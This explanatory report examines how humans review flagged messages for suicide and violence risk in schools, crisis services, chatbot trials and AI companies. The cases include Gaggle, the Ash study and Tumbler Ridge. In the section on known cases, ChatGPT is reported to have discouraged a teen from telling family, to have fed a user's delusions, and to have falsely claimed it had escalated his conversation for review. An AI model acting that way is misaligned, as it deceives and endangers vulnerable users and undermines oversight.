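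Much of the evidence for lost skill also comes from people who used AI to do their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This supports Bainbridge's claim that people need practice to acquire a skill, but it does not show that reviewing a machine's decisions makes an experienced reviewer worse.

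Bodkin and colleagues also quote people at leading AI companies, including the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In several open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human reviewers have left fewer comments per line. This could mean that people check less, or that automatic reviewers catch more of the simple problems first. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask staff to explain their work without help from AI, and that the work be halted if nobody can.

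Some experimental evidence supports holding people accountable. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. But accountability could backfire with crisis reviewers if managers hold them accountable only for needless reports.

### Can a legal requirement for oversight give false assurance?

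Legislators often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. In his view, the requirement then makes things worse by giving a false sense of security. Governments can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is supposed to catch its errors, and when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

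Green wanted to require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

Others accept much of the criticism but are more hopeful about oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They argue that organizations should assign oversight deliberately and divide it among several groups. One group might check individual outputs, another might look for patterns in the system's errors, and a third might enforce the rules. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep human oversight, but with better design, training and working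 conditions.

These replies dispute whether oversight is likely to meet Green's demand for evidence, not the demand itself. An organization that has to show that its overseers reduce harm must measure how often they catch errors.

Green's criticism applies to some claims about crisis review more than others. In the worked example, a reviewer with a neutral criterion cuts the number of reports from 10,890 to 2,342 but also dismisses 143 real crises. This spares thousands of people needless reports. But if a company presents human review as protection against missed crises, the assurance is false, because reviewers see only what the filter flagged. They can add to the 100 crises it missed but can't reduce that number.

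The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

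Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency, and AI in certain regulated products, including some medical devices. The list does not name filters that look for crises in a company's own chatbot, and many of them may therefore fall outside the article.

The requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

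Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may not be enough. Skitka's participants who learned about the bias followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions, but they missed just as many of the events it failed to flag. For one use, remote identification by face or other physical features, the Act generally also requires at least two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, but they shared a screen and worked together, so the experiment did not test separate verification.

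## Human screening for suicide risk in schools, on crisis lines and in chatbot trials

Schools, crisis lines and researchers already have people check messages for signs of suicide risk, often after software has sorted the messages. This work is much closer to reviewing AI conversations than watching a dial or searching pictures of baggage is. But the records mostly cover what reviewers reported and contain little about what they missed.

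### How a school alert reaches a person

Many US school districts monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reported that one company, Gaggle, covered about 6 million students in some 1,500 districts. As at a chatbot company, a filter searches large amounts of mostly harmless writing and people judge what it flags. Some of the flagged text came from students' role-play with AI chatbots.

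In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) described an automated filter followed by two stages of human review. The filter uses keywords and machine learning to find possible signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence. A reviewer then reads the flagged item and the text around it. If it seems concerning, a second reviewer studies the full context and decides how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school about less urgent concerns and phones a designated official about immediate threats. If nobody answers after three attempts and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, the company asks the police to check on the student.

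The letter called the reviewers "highly trained", but eight former reviewers gave a different account in *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022). The company used only about two dozen employees and as many as 600 contractors at a time, who did the first stage of review. Hundreds of the contractors were paid $10 an hour. Contractors said their training consisted of a slideshow and an online quiz, and none of those interviewed had worked in school safety or mental health. Gaggle replied that the first stage required common sense and little training, and that contractors passed on anything doubtful.

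Gaggle's reviewers were under pressure to judge 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The reviewer in the worked example has three minutes per item. Some items were long chat logs, and one reviewer welcomed harmless items because he could dismiss them quickly and spend longer on the rest. Another, who sometimes worked from the bleachers at her children's basketball games, admitted she was "sort of half-assing it". Former staff who talk to a reporter may be unusually dissatisfied, but Gaggle's chief executive defended the pace, saying that people who need more time may not be right for the job.

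Managers could also make reviewers less willing to report doubtful cases by dismissing their concerns. Molly McElligott, a former employee, reported what looked like an inappropriate relationship between an adult and a child, and was told that she was being overdramatic.

According to its letter, Gaggle trains its filter on about 45 million items that its reviewers have labeled as concerning or irrelevant, and updates it every four to eight weeks. The filter may therefore learn to repeat hurried reviewers' mistakes. Gaggle tests each new version on another 25 million labeled items, but if the same reviewers label those too, the test can't reveal their mistakes.

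Trained staff also screen alerts from GoGuardian Beacon, a competing product, before schools receive them, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

### How many alerts schools receive

Real concerns are very rare in students' writing. In an advertisement in METAA's 2022 buyers' guide, Gaggle said it had analyzed more than 10.1 billion items in the 2020–21 school year and found over 360,000 incidents that required a district's attention, or about one in 28,000 items. Its staff spent 357,074 hours on review, roughly an hour for each incident.

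The filter made concerns more common in the review queue, but apparently not by much. Conor Scott, a former contractor, told Keierleber that the flagged material, which included pictures of sunsets and essays about World War II, was harmless "99% of the time". His figure is an estimate from memory, but others also described the content as mostly mundane. In 2017, Gaggle wrote that its moderators reviewed more than a million blocked communications a month, according to BuzzFeed News' *Revealed*.

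Records from four school districts that used Gaggle give some idea of what remains after human review. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported the figures for Lawrence and Polk County, and Bryan and Lurye reported those for Vancouver and Owasso.

| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | School officials considered almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
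| Vancouver, Washington | One year | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | This was about 10% of students |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Nearly 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 cases led to involuntary hospitalization |

The Lawrence figures are the most useful because officials judged the alerts. More than 200 false alarms came from homework. One former student said the system flagged her for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health". If Gaggle followed the process described in its letter, two people should have read such items before the school heard about them.

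Even so, "nonissue" was the officials' opinion, and an alert they took seriously was not necessarily a crisis. In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to hospitalization, but that was the authorities' decision and doesn't establish whether the student was in danger.

The districts' alert figures are hard to compare. In one year, Vancouver received alerts for one student in ten. The safety program in Polk County, which has more than 100,000 students, received fewer than 500 alerts in four years. The districts probably used different settings or counted different kinds of alert, since their students are unlikely to differ that much.

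Software without human review can produce far more alerts. New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, uses the free version of Bark. The Pitch reports that Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, or at least 500 per student. Staff give priority to some students who trigger alerts repeatedly. This makes the work manageable, but a student whose first alert is serious could have to wait.

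Independent research on accuracy is scarce. Kate Prince and her co-authors examined tens of thousands of GoGuardian results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and found that false positives heavily outweighed accurate flags, though their analysis concerned whether websites were harmful, not whether students were suicidal. Two privacy organizations cited by WHYY, a public broadcaster, say that no outside research shows that such tools accurately identify students considering self-harm. A 2023 study by the research institute RAND, cited by Bryan and Lurye, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

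### What false alarms cannot show about misses

A school can't work out from its count of false alarms how many students in danger the reviewers missed. If one flagged item in 100 is a real concern, as Scott's recollection implies, and one in three of the reports that reach a school is real, roughly as in Lawrence, then the reviewers have raised the odds of a real concern from 1:99 to 1:2, a factor of about 50.

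Reviewers with a d′ of 3 can do this while reporting about 80% of the real concerns in their queue. Reviewers with a d′ of 2 need a much stricter criterion and report only about 31%. Schools would see the same proportion of false alarms in both cases.

To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to examine the items that reviewers dismissed. After 30 days, Gaggle deletes material that it doesn't consider an incident, so nobody can review it if a student is harmed months later. Even a complete archive would omit students who avoid the system. A counselor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that the software is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know they are being flagged.

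Outcomes could provide better evidence than alerts, but they are hard to attribute to software. The school district in Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon in 2020. It had none in the next four years, and GoGuardian takes credit for that. At the earlier rate, about eight students would have died, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But the district had also set up a community-wide mental health program, and Tracy Clements, its former director of counseling, doesn't give the software full credit. Districts may also be most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad period, and suicides would probably have fallen afterward anyway.

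### When the alert reaches the school

Some alerts have clearly led to timely help. Clements learned that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. When she couldn't reach the parents, she drove to the student's home and saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table.

Even when the filter and reviewers catch a crisis, something as ordinary as a missing phone number can delay help or make the alert useless. Gaggle's letter describes a Friday evening when a Texas principal received an alert about a student at risk of suicide while the district's information system was down. He, the assistant principal and the police chief hurried to the school to find the parents' contact details on paper. They reached the mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills.

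Keierleber analyzed 1,300 Gaggle reports from the first six months of the pandemic and found that only 25% reached officials between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on school days, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The spy tech that followed kids home*. The official who received them found the volume overwhelming at first, according to an article republished by Giving Compass.

Companies therefore need someone else to contact at night. GoGuardian Beacon emails a school counselor, or phones if the risk seems very high, but outside school hours it contacts another person in the county. Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) says that in some districts these contacts include the police. WHYY reports that police in Baltimore answered these alerts when school staff were unavailable. An officer can respond at 2 a.m., but probably knows less about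 the student than a counselor does.

A quick response to a false alarm can do serious harm. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday, which set off an alert from Gaggle's software. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in jail. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have used the alert as a "teachable moment".

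A school may also have nobody to act on the alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, said that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention without enough mental health counselors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counselor.

### Crisis lines and social networks

People who write to crisis text lines are asking for help, so nobody has to search ordinary chats for a crisis, but there may not be enough counselors to answer everyone at once. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, has used software to move people who seem to be at high risk to the front of the queue.

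Ranking someone too low delays their help, but wrongly filtering them out can prevent it entirely. If 60 people are waiting and a counselor becomes free every minute, someone the software wrongly ranks last waits an hour instead of a minute. The best measure of a ranking system is therefore how long people at high risk wait, not how many eventually get an answer.

Social networks must search ordinary conversation, as chatbot companies do. Lurye describes a false alarm in which a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours.

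Chatbots often respond to a crisis by giving the user a hotline number, which leaves it to the person in danger to contact the hotline. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that there is little evidence that this works. He describes only one study of uptake, by the online mental health service Koko, in which roughly a third of users said they would follow through. Nobody verified how many contacted a crisis service, and Insel thinks the number was probably far lower.

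### Trials in which clinicians watched the chatbot

Most published tests of therapy chatbots have not reported any human monitoring while people used the chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries. Only two studies reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what counted as an adverse event. The review concluded that crises and safety failures had most likely gone undetected.

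Among the exceptions, the chatbots Clare and Emohaa had moderators who monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content. Trained counselors supervised VCounselor's responses in real time. Clinicians monitored Limbic Care's conversations for harmful replies when it was used within group therapy in Britain's National Health Service.

Therabot had the most thorough supervision. A crisis detection model screened users' messages, and clinicians supervised all of the chatbot's responses. Staff had to correct the chatbot 13 times, for instance when it gave inappropriate medical advice. This count includes only the chatbot errors that staff noticed, so it does not show how many they missed or how reliably they recognized a user in crisis.

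The Therabot trial also left out the people at greatest risk. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, it excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Four other studies in their review excluded people with suicidal thoughts too. This is a sensible precaution with an unproven treatment, but it removes most of the cases that would test the monitoring. Olisaeloka and colleagues say reading every interaction is unlikely to be practical outside research, and suggest filters to select conversations for human review.

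Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues used that approach in a 2026 pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*. They had 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression talk to a chatbot made by Spring Health, the researchers' employer. Participants were supposed to use it for at least an hour a week for two weeks. The study excluded anyone who had had thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness or was in psychotherapy.

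A classifier monitored the conversations in real time and alerted clinicians to possible harm to the user, harm to others or harm from others. The researchers had set it to be highly sensitive. Clinicians reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours to decide whether to phone the participant.

Ten participants, or 8%, triggered one alert each. Five alerts were about self-harm, two about harm to others and three about harm from others. None met the threshold for a phone call. The self-harm alerts came from people who had, for example, mentioned death when talking about a panic attack or a loved one, or said they felt like a burden. Clinicians found no suicidal thoughts in any of these five people.

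This result shows that a small team can review a few alerts quickly, but not that the monitoring would catch a crisis. If participants had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at the 0.15% weekly rate that OpenAI estimated for its users, 125 people would have produced about 0.4 such cases in two weeks. The exclusions should have made such cases even rarer. The study would therefore probably have found no crises whether its monitoring worked well or badly. With only ten transcripts to read, the clinicians were also unlikely to tire or start ignoring alerts.

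Another pilot relied on participants to report a crisis themselves. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) gave Romanian university students a chatbot to use between four weekly group counseling sessions. Nineteen students started the program and 17 completed it. The study excluded students who had a current psychiatric disorder or were taking psychiatric medication. It also aimed to exclude those with suicidal thoughts, although its cutoff allowed a score of 1 out of 3 on the relevant question.

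The students could flag a conversation as inappropriate or potentially harmful, which would send it to a therapist for urgent review. Nobody did, but students had to object to a conversation to flag it, and a student in danger might have found the conversation helpful. One participant used the chatbot during what they described as "sort of a panic attack" and said it calmed them down.

Students could also share conversations with a therapist, but few did. The averages in the paper imply that the 17 students had 74 conversations and shared 31. One student accounted for 26 of the shared conversations, so the other 16 shared only five of their 48. If one of the 43 unshared conversations had contained a crisis, no therapist would have learned of it from the chatbot.

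### The Ash study

Slingshot AI's study of its chatbot Ash is more informative because it examined people using the product in ordinary life and did not exclude those with suicidal thoughts. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to recognize risk and offer crisis resources, such as the US hotline 988. A separate classifier monitors users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects suicide risk.

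Stamatis and colleagues took 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model acting as a judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
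| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags needed from the judge | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read the remaining | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm, not suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact another person but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who had wanted to cut themselves, and the user later said the urge had gone away. Ash had given that user crisis resources a week earlier.

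In December, the researchers required more flags before clinicians read a conversation, because the September threshold had produced more false positives than clinicians could sustainably review. Clinicians read about six conversations for every confirmed case in September and about two in December. But nobody read the December conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, so the number of confirmed cases for that month may be too low.

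### Why 0.38% is not the classifier's miss rate

The study reports a failure rate of 0.38% (3 out of 800). Insel described these three as "false negatives" and found the results reassuring. The percentage is not the share of crises that the classifier missed, though it is easy to read it that way.

In the three failures, neither the classifier nor the chatbot provided crisis resources. Whether users receive those resources matters more to them than which system provides them. But the 800 conversations in the denominator include 264 that clinicians read and judged not to be cases, and 456 that they did not check in this part of the study. Including harmless conversations lowers the failure rate but does not make users safer.

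The classifier missed all 80 of the cases that clinicians confirmed. If all 456 conversations it flagged were real cases, it missed 80 of 536, or about 15%. If only half were real, it missed 80 of 308, or 26%.

The random sample described earlier suggests that many of the 456 were not real cases. It contained six cases in 600, or 1%, which would mean about 200 in the full 20,000. The classifier would then have missed 80 of 200, or 40%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 2.2%, there would be only around 430 cases, and the classifier would have missed about 19% of them. A miss rate of 15% is therefore probably too low.

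The clinicians may instead have overlooked some cases in the random sample. They found cases in only one conversation in 100 there, but in almost one in four of those the judge had selected. If rarity affects reading as it affects visual search, they would have missed a larger share of the cases in the random sample. Clinicians could help resolve this by reading a sample of the 456.

The judge flagged 800 conversations, but the other 19,200 may also contain crises. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations and found no cases among the 589 that the judge had not flagged under the December rule. When a sample of n contains no cases, statisticians often take 3/n as the upper limit of the plausible rate, which here is about 0.5%. At that rate, the 19,200 conversations would contain nearly 100 cases. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size can't detect very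 rare kinds of failure.

The judge's instructions may have made it miss some cases. They included a warning that needless flags do serious harm and a statement that the classifier had not flagged the conversation, which was false for hundreds of conversations. An independent check would work better without information about the classifier's decision.

The study also doesn't show what happened to users afterwards. It counts a response as successful if the user received crisis resources, and Insel's doubts about hotline numbers apply here too. People who agreed to share their data may differ from other users, and people who use a mental health chatbot may state their problems more openly than users of general-purpose chatbots.

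### What the studies reveal about the reviewers

None of these chatbot studies gave reviewers conversations with known crises to find out how many they would miss. The Ash study used the clinicians' own judgments as the standard, so a case that both psychologists missed would count as harmless. Researchers have tested chatbots themselves in a similar way. In one study in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, simulated suicidal messages exposed a serious failure in a chatbot called HopeBot, which replied with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

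The Ash study does include some indirect evidence about individual reviewers. The two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97%. The 80 confirmed cases received up to two initial readings each, or about 160 in total. Even if all 11 disagreements were cases that one psychologist missed and the third reviewer confirmed, the misses would be only about 7% of those readings.

That is much lower than the 69% that school reviewers with a d′ of 2 would miss in the earlier calculation, but the psychologists had much easier conditions. They were specialists reading a few hundred conversations for research, and almost a quarter of those conversations were real cases. Gaggle's contractors had 12 seconds per item and, if Scott's recollection is right, found a real concern in about one item in 100. Measuring agreement also can't detect mistakes the psychologists shared, because if a user's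 meaning was so well hidden that both missed it, the study would count that as agreement.

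## What is known of human review at AI companies

Outsiders know about human review at AI companies mostly from cases that ended badly and became public when families sued, journalists obtained chat logs, or governments demanded explanations. These cases can show where a company's process failed, but not how often it fails, because outsiders don't know how many crises the same process handled well.

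In some of these cases, no reviewer read the conversation. In others, staff took it seriously but did not tell the police, or a warning came late or never went out. None clearly involves a reviewer who read a crisis signal and overlooked it, but that is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because a reviewer who dismisses a conversation as harmless leaves little record of the decision. By contrast, lawyers can later demand the records that staff leave when they ban an account or argue about calling the police.

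### Conversations that no reviewer read

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for distress, and the company learned of the problem from emails to its leaders. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and others received a wave of messages from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the problem "on our radar".

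Emails to a chief executive are a poor way to find crises. People elated by what a chatbot has told them may well write to the company, but people who are withdrawn or suicidal probably won't. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Reporters found these cases one by one, so the true number is probably higher.

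Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in California whose case Morrin cites, was one of the dead. ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The chatbot did not intervene even though multiple messages had been flagged for self-harm, according to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*. In their complaint, the parents count 377 flagged messages, 23 of them flagged with more than 90% confidence. They allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation or sent one to a human reviewer.

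If the allegation is correct, the classifier detected the danger but no system passed its flags to a person, so neither a more accurate classifier nor a more attentive reviewer would have helped Raine. In the worked example, every flag puts a conversation in the review queue, but a company can also record a flag as a score in a database that nobody reads. Even in August 2025, four months after Raine's death, the only human review that OpenAI described was for threats to other people.

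Allan Brooks had a similar experience the following month, though he survived it. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A filter can therefore look for signs of a crisis in the chatbot's replies as well as in the user's messages.

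When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, then insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. Both statements were false, and they were dangerous because a user who believes someone is already looking into the matter has less reason to contact anyone.

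The transcripts contain more than a million words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 70 hours to read them all. The reviewer in the worked example, who has three minutes, would read 720 words, less than 0.1% of the total.

Users sometimes send conversations to the company themselves. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026), a sworn statement for a lawsuit against OpenAI, describes how Doe's ex-boyfriend became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea with ChatGPT. When she urged him to seek help in July 2025, he answered that ChatGPT had rated him a "level 10 in sanity". He copied her on emails to OpenAI that contained his chats. Customer service staff can therefore end up reviewing conversations too, and they may have no training in recognizing a crisis.

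In another case, OpenAI says it learned in late April 2025 of a shooting at Florida State University, then identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to the police. Mother Jones (2026) quotes this statement in an article on lawsuits whose plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of knowing about earlier attacks and doing nothing about the risk. The statement does not show that a filter or a reviewer had noticed the account before the shooting. Florida has opened a criminal investigation, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

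### Tumbler Ridge

About eight months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's filter flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it. The shooting, in February 2026, killed eight people. The suspect, an 18-year-old who also died, allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at the local secondary school, five of them children.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). Victims and their families have given another account in lawsuits, which were covered by Michigan Public (2026) in April and by OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) in September.

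| | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | An automated system detected the account | The system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Reviewers' finding | No credible and imminent planning that met the threshold for telling the police | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| Decision in June 2025 | Ban the account without telling the police | Leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police |
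| Second account | The company discovered it after the shooting | The company failed to act while the conversations continued |

The plaintiffs blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, and allege that the company put its reputation ahead of safety. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The denial leaves open whether somebody else overruled the investigators. Altman has apologized to the town for not reporting the account. British Columbia has also sued the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

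The two accounts of the reviewers' finding may be compatible. OpenAI's threshold required credible and imminent planning, and the investigators could have considered the threat credible without being able to show it was imminent. It probably wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense in June 2025, since the attack was eight months away. A company that requires imminence will not report people who plan slowly, even if its reviewers recognize the threat.

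The filter selected the account, and the people who read the conversations found them serious enough for a ban, so this was a failure of judgment or policy rather than vigilance. If a reviewer had been tired, bored or too ready to assume that unflagged conversations were safe, the account would probably have stayed open because nobody noticed anything wrong. Shorter shifts or a second reader would not have changed the outcome if the rule, or the manager who applied it, prevented a report.

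In signal detection terms, OpenAI had one criterion for banning a user and a higher one for telling the police. The evidence about this account fell between them. Suppose that failing to report a future attacker is 1,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. By the formula for choosing a criterion, a report is then justified if the probability of an attack is above about one in 1,000. If the police could prevent only one in ten of the attacks reported to them, a report would have a tenth of the benefit, and the probability would have to exceed about 1%. Both figures are far below what most people would call credible and imminent.

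But a low threshold means many needless reports. If each person reported had a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker, the police would investigate about 999 harmless people for every attacker, and a false alarm can lead to an arrest, as it did for the 13-year-old in Tennessee. The police can, however, look into a report quietly, and they may know things the company does not, such as whether the person owns a gun. How a company should weigh these considerations depends on values as well as evidence, and reviewers can't settle that while judging individual conversations.

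O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to change its referral policy several months before her letter, and that under the more flexible criteria it would report the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on its filter's violence thresholds.

The same evidence would lead to a different decision under a different rule, which supports the view that the problem was the criterion. But it is easy to say after an attack that one would have reported the attacker. A fairer test would mix the original conversations with similar ones from banned users who harmed nobody, and give them all to reviewers who didn't know which were which. If the reviewers reported this account along with hundreds of others, the new policy would be more cautious but no better at identifying attackers.

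The letter also leaves unclear whether the new criteria were in force before February 2026. If they were, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and would have had a chance to report this one before the attack. A company that loosens its criteria can easily identify people to reconsider, because it has already read their conversations and found them alarming.

The ban may have made the shooter harder to watch. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognizing returning users did not connect it to the first. The company discovered the second account only after the police had released her name. Until then, the filter processed her new conversations without the history that had worried the investigators. The shooter discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, as Dupré reported in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026),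 drawing on an investigation by Mother Jones. The case therefore includes two of the three failures. Reviewers saw the first account but nobody told the police, and the second account apparently never reached a reviewer.

### A team that could not keep up

Reviewers can also recognize a crisis too late to help. The investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center describes "a tiny group" at OpenAI that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

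The size of the review team affects how long flagged conversations wait. In August 2025, OpenAI described the people who review threats to others as "a small team". If ten reviewers each read for seven hours a day, at three minutes per conversation, they could judge 1,400 conversations a day. The filter in the worked example selects 10,890 from every million, so a service with a million conversations a day would need about 78 reviewers. With ten, the backlog would grow by almost 9,500 a day. After one week, a newly flagged conversation would wait about 47 days if the team took them in order.

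A company can shorten the queue by making its filter stricter. If the filter's two bell curves have the same width, its d′ is about 3.6. It would then catch about 670 of the 1,000 crises, instead of 900, if it flagged only 1,400 conversations a day. The reviewers would keep up, and the company could truthfully report that they handled every flagged conversation promptly. But the number of people in crisis whom no reviewer saw would rise from 100 to about 330.

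It is hard for outsiders to tell failures of staffing from failures of the filter that selects conversations for review. A company with too few reviewers may respond late, or it may make the filter stricter so that its staff can handle the work. Outsiders can notice a late response but not a conversation that the filter never selected. The company could also tell its reviewers to read faster, which would be even harder to detect from outside and would probably make them miss more signals.

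### The test of parental alerts

In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its test of ChatGPT for Teens. The product failed in five key areas, and the testers rated it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). One failure was that it sent no parental alerts for any of the more than a dozen test accounts.

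Even a system that alerted parents only a quarter of the time would have only about a 3% chance of sending no alerts in 12 separate tests, so something must have affected many of the tests in the same way. OpenAI says that linking two accounts can take hours, which could have had this effect. If alerts were working in only three of the tests, the same system would have had a 42% chance of sending none in those three. The tests would then be weak evidence of how well the filter and the reviewers recognize distress.

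That explanation would point to a different fault, a delay between linking the accounts and receiving alerts. A parent may link them because something frightening has just happened, and would then have no protection during the hours when it might matter most. Unless the product warns parents about the delay, they may be reassured when no alert comes.

The testers' method could also have led reviewers to dismiss real flags. A new account has no history, and OpenAI's reviewers consider patterns over time in other kinds of cases. A conversation written by an adult to set off an alert may not read like one written by a teenager in distress. These possibilities would make the test less representative, but they don't excuse the result, since some teenagers in distress will also have new accounts and write in ways that seem artificial.

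OpenAI could largely settle the matter from its own records by checking, for each test account, when the link became active, whether the filter flagged anything, and whether a reviewer dismissed the flag. Chakarian notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT around the same time. But usage figures and the number of alerts sent can't answer the question, because both leave out the teenagers whose parents should have been alerted but weren't.

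### What other companies disclose

Other companies have disclosed even less about how they review crises, and much of what they disclose concerns people who read chats to improve the product. Joseph Cox reported in 404 Media that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed it uses human review for this purpose. In December 2025, Anthropic also described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations and automatically displays a banner with sources of help, without a person having to read the conversation first.

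Google tells Gemini users in its privacy notice that human reviewers, including contractors, read some of their chats. Meta's terms for its AI products allow the company to review conversations automatically or manually. Neither document was written to explain crisis review, and neither states whether anyone would read a message about suicide on the day it was sent. In June 2026, two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking ChatGPT and Gemini to shootings and suicides, and urged both companies to act immediately (Foushee and Thompson, 2026).

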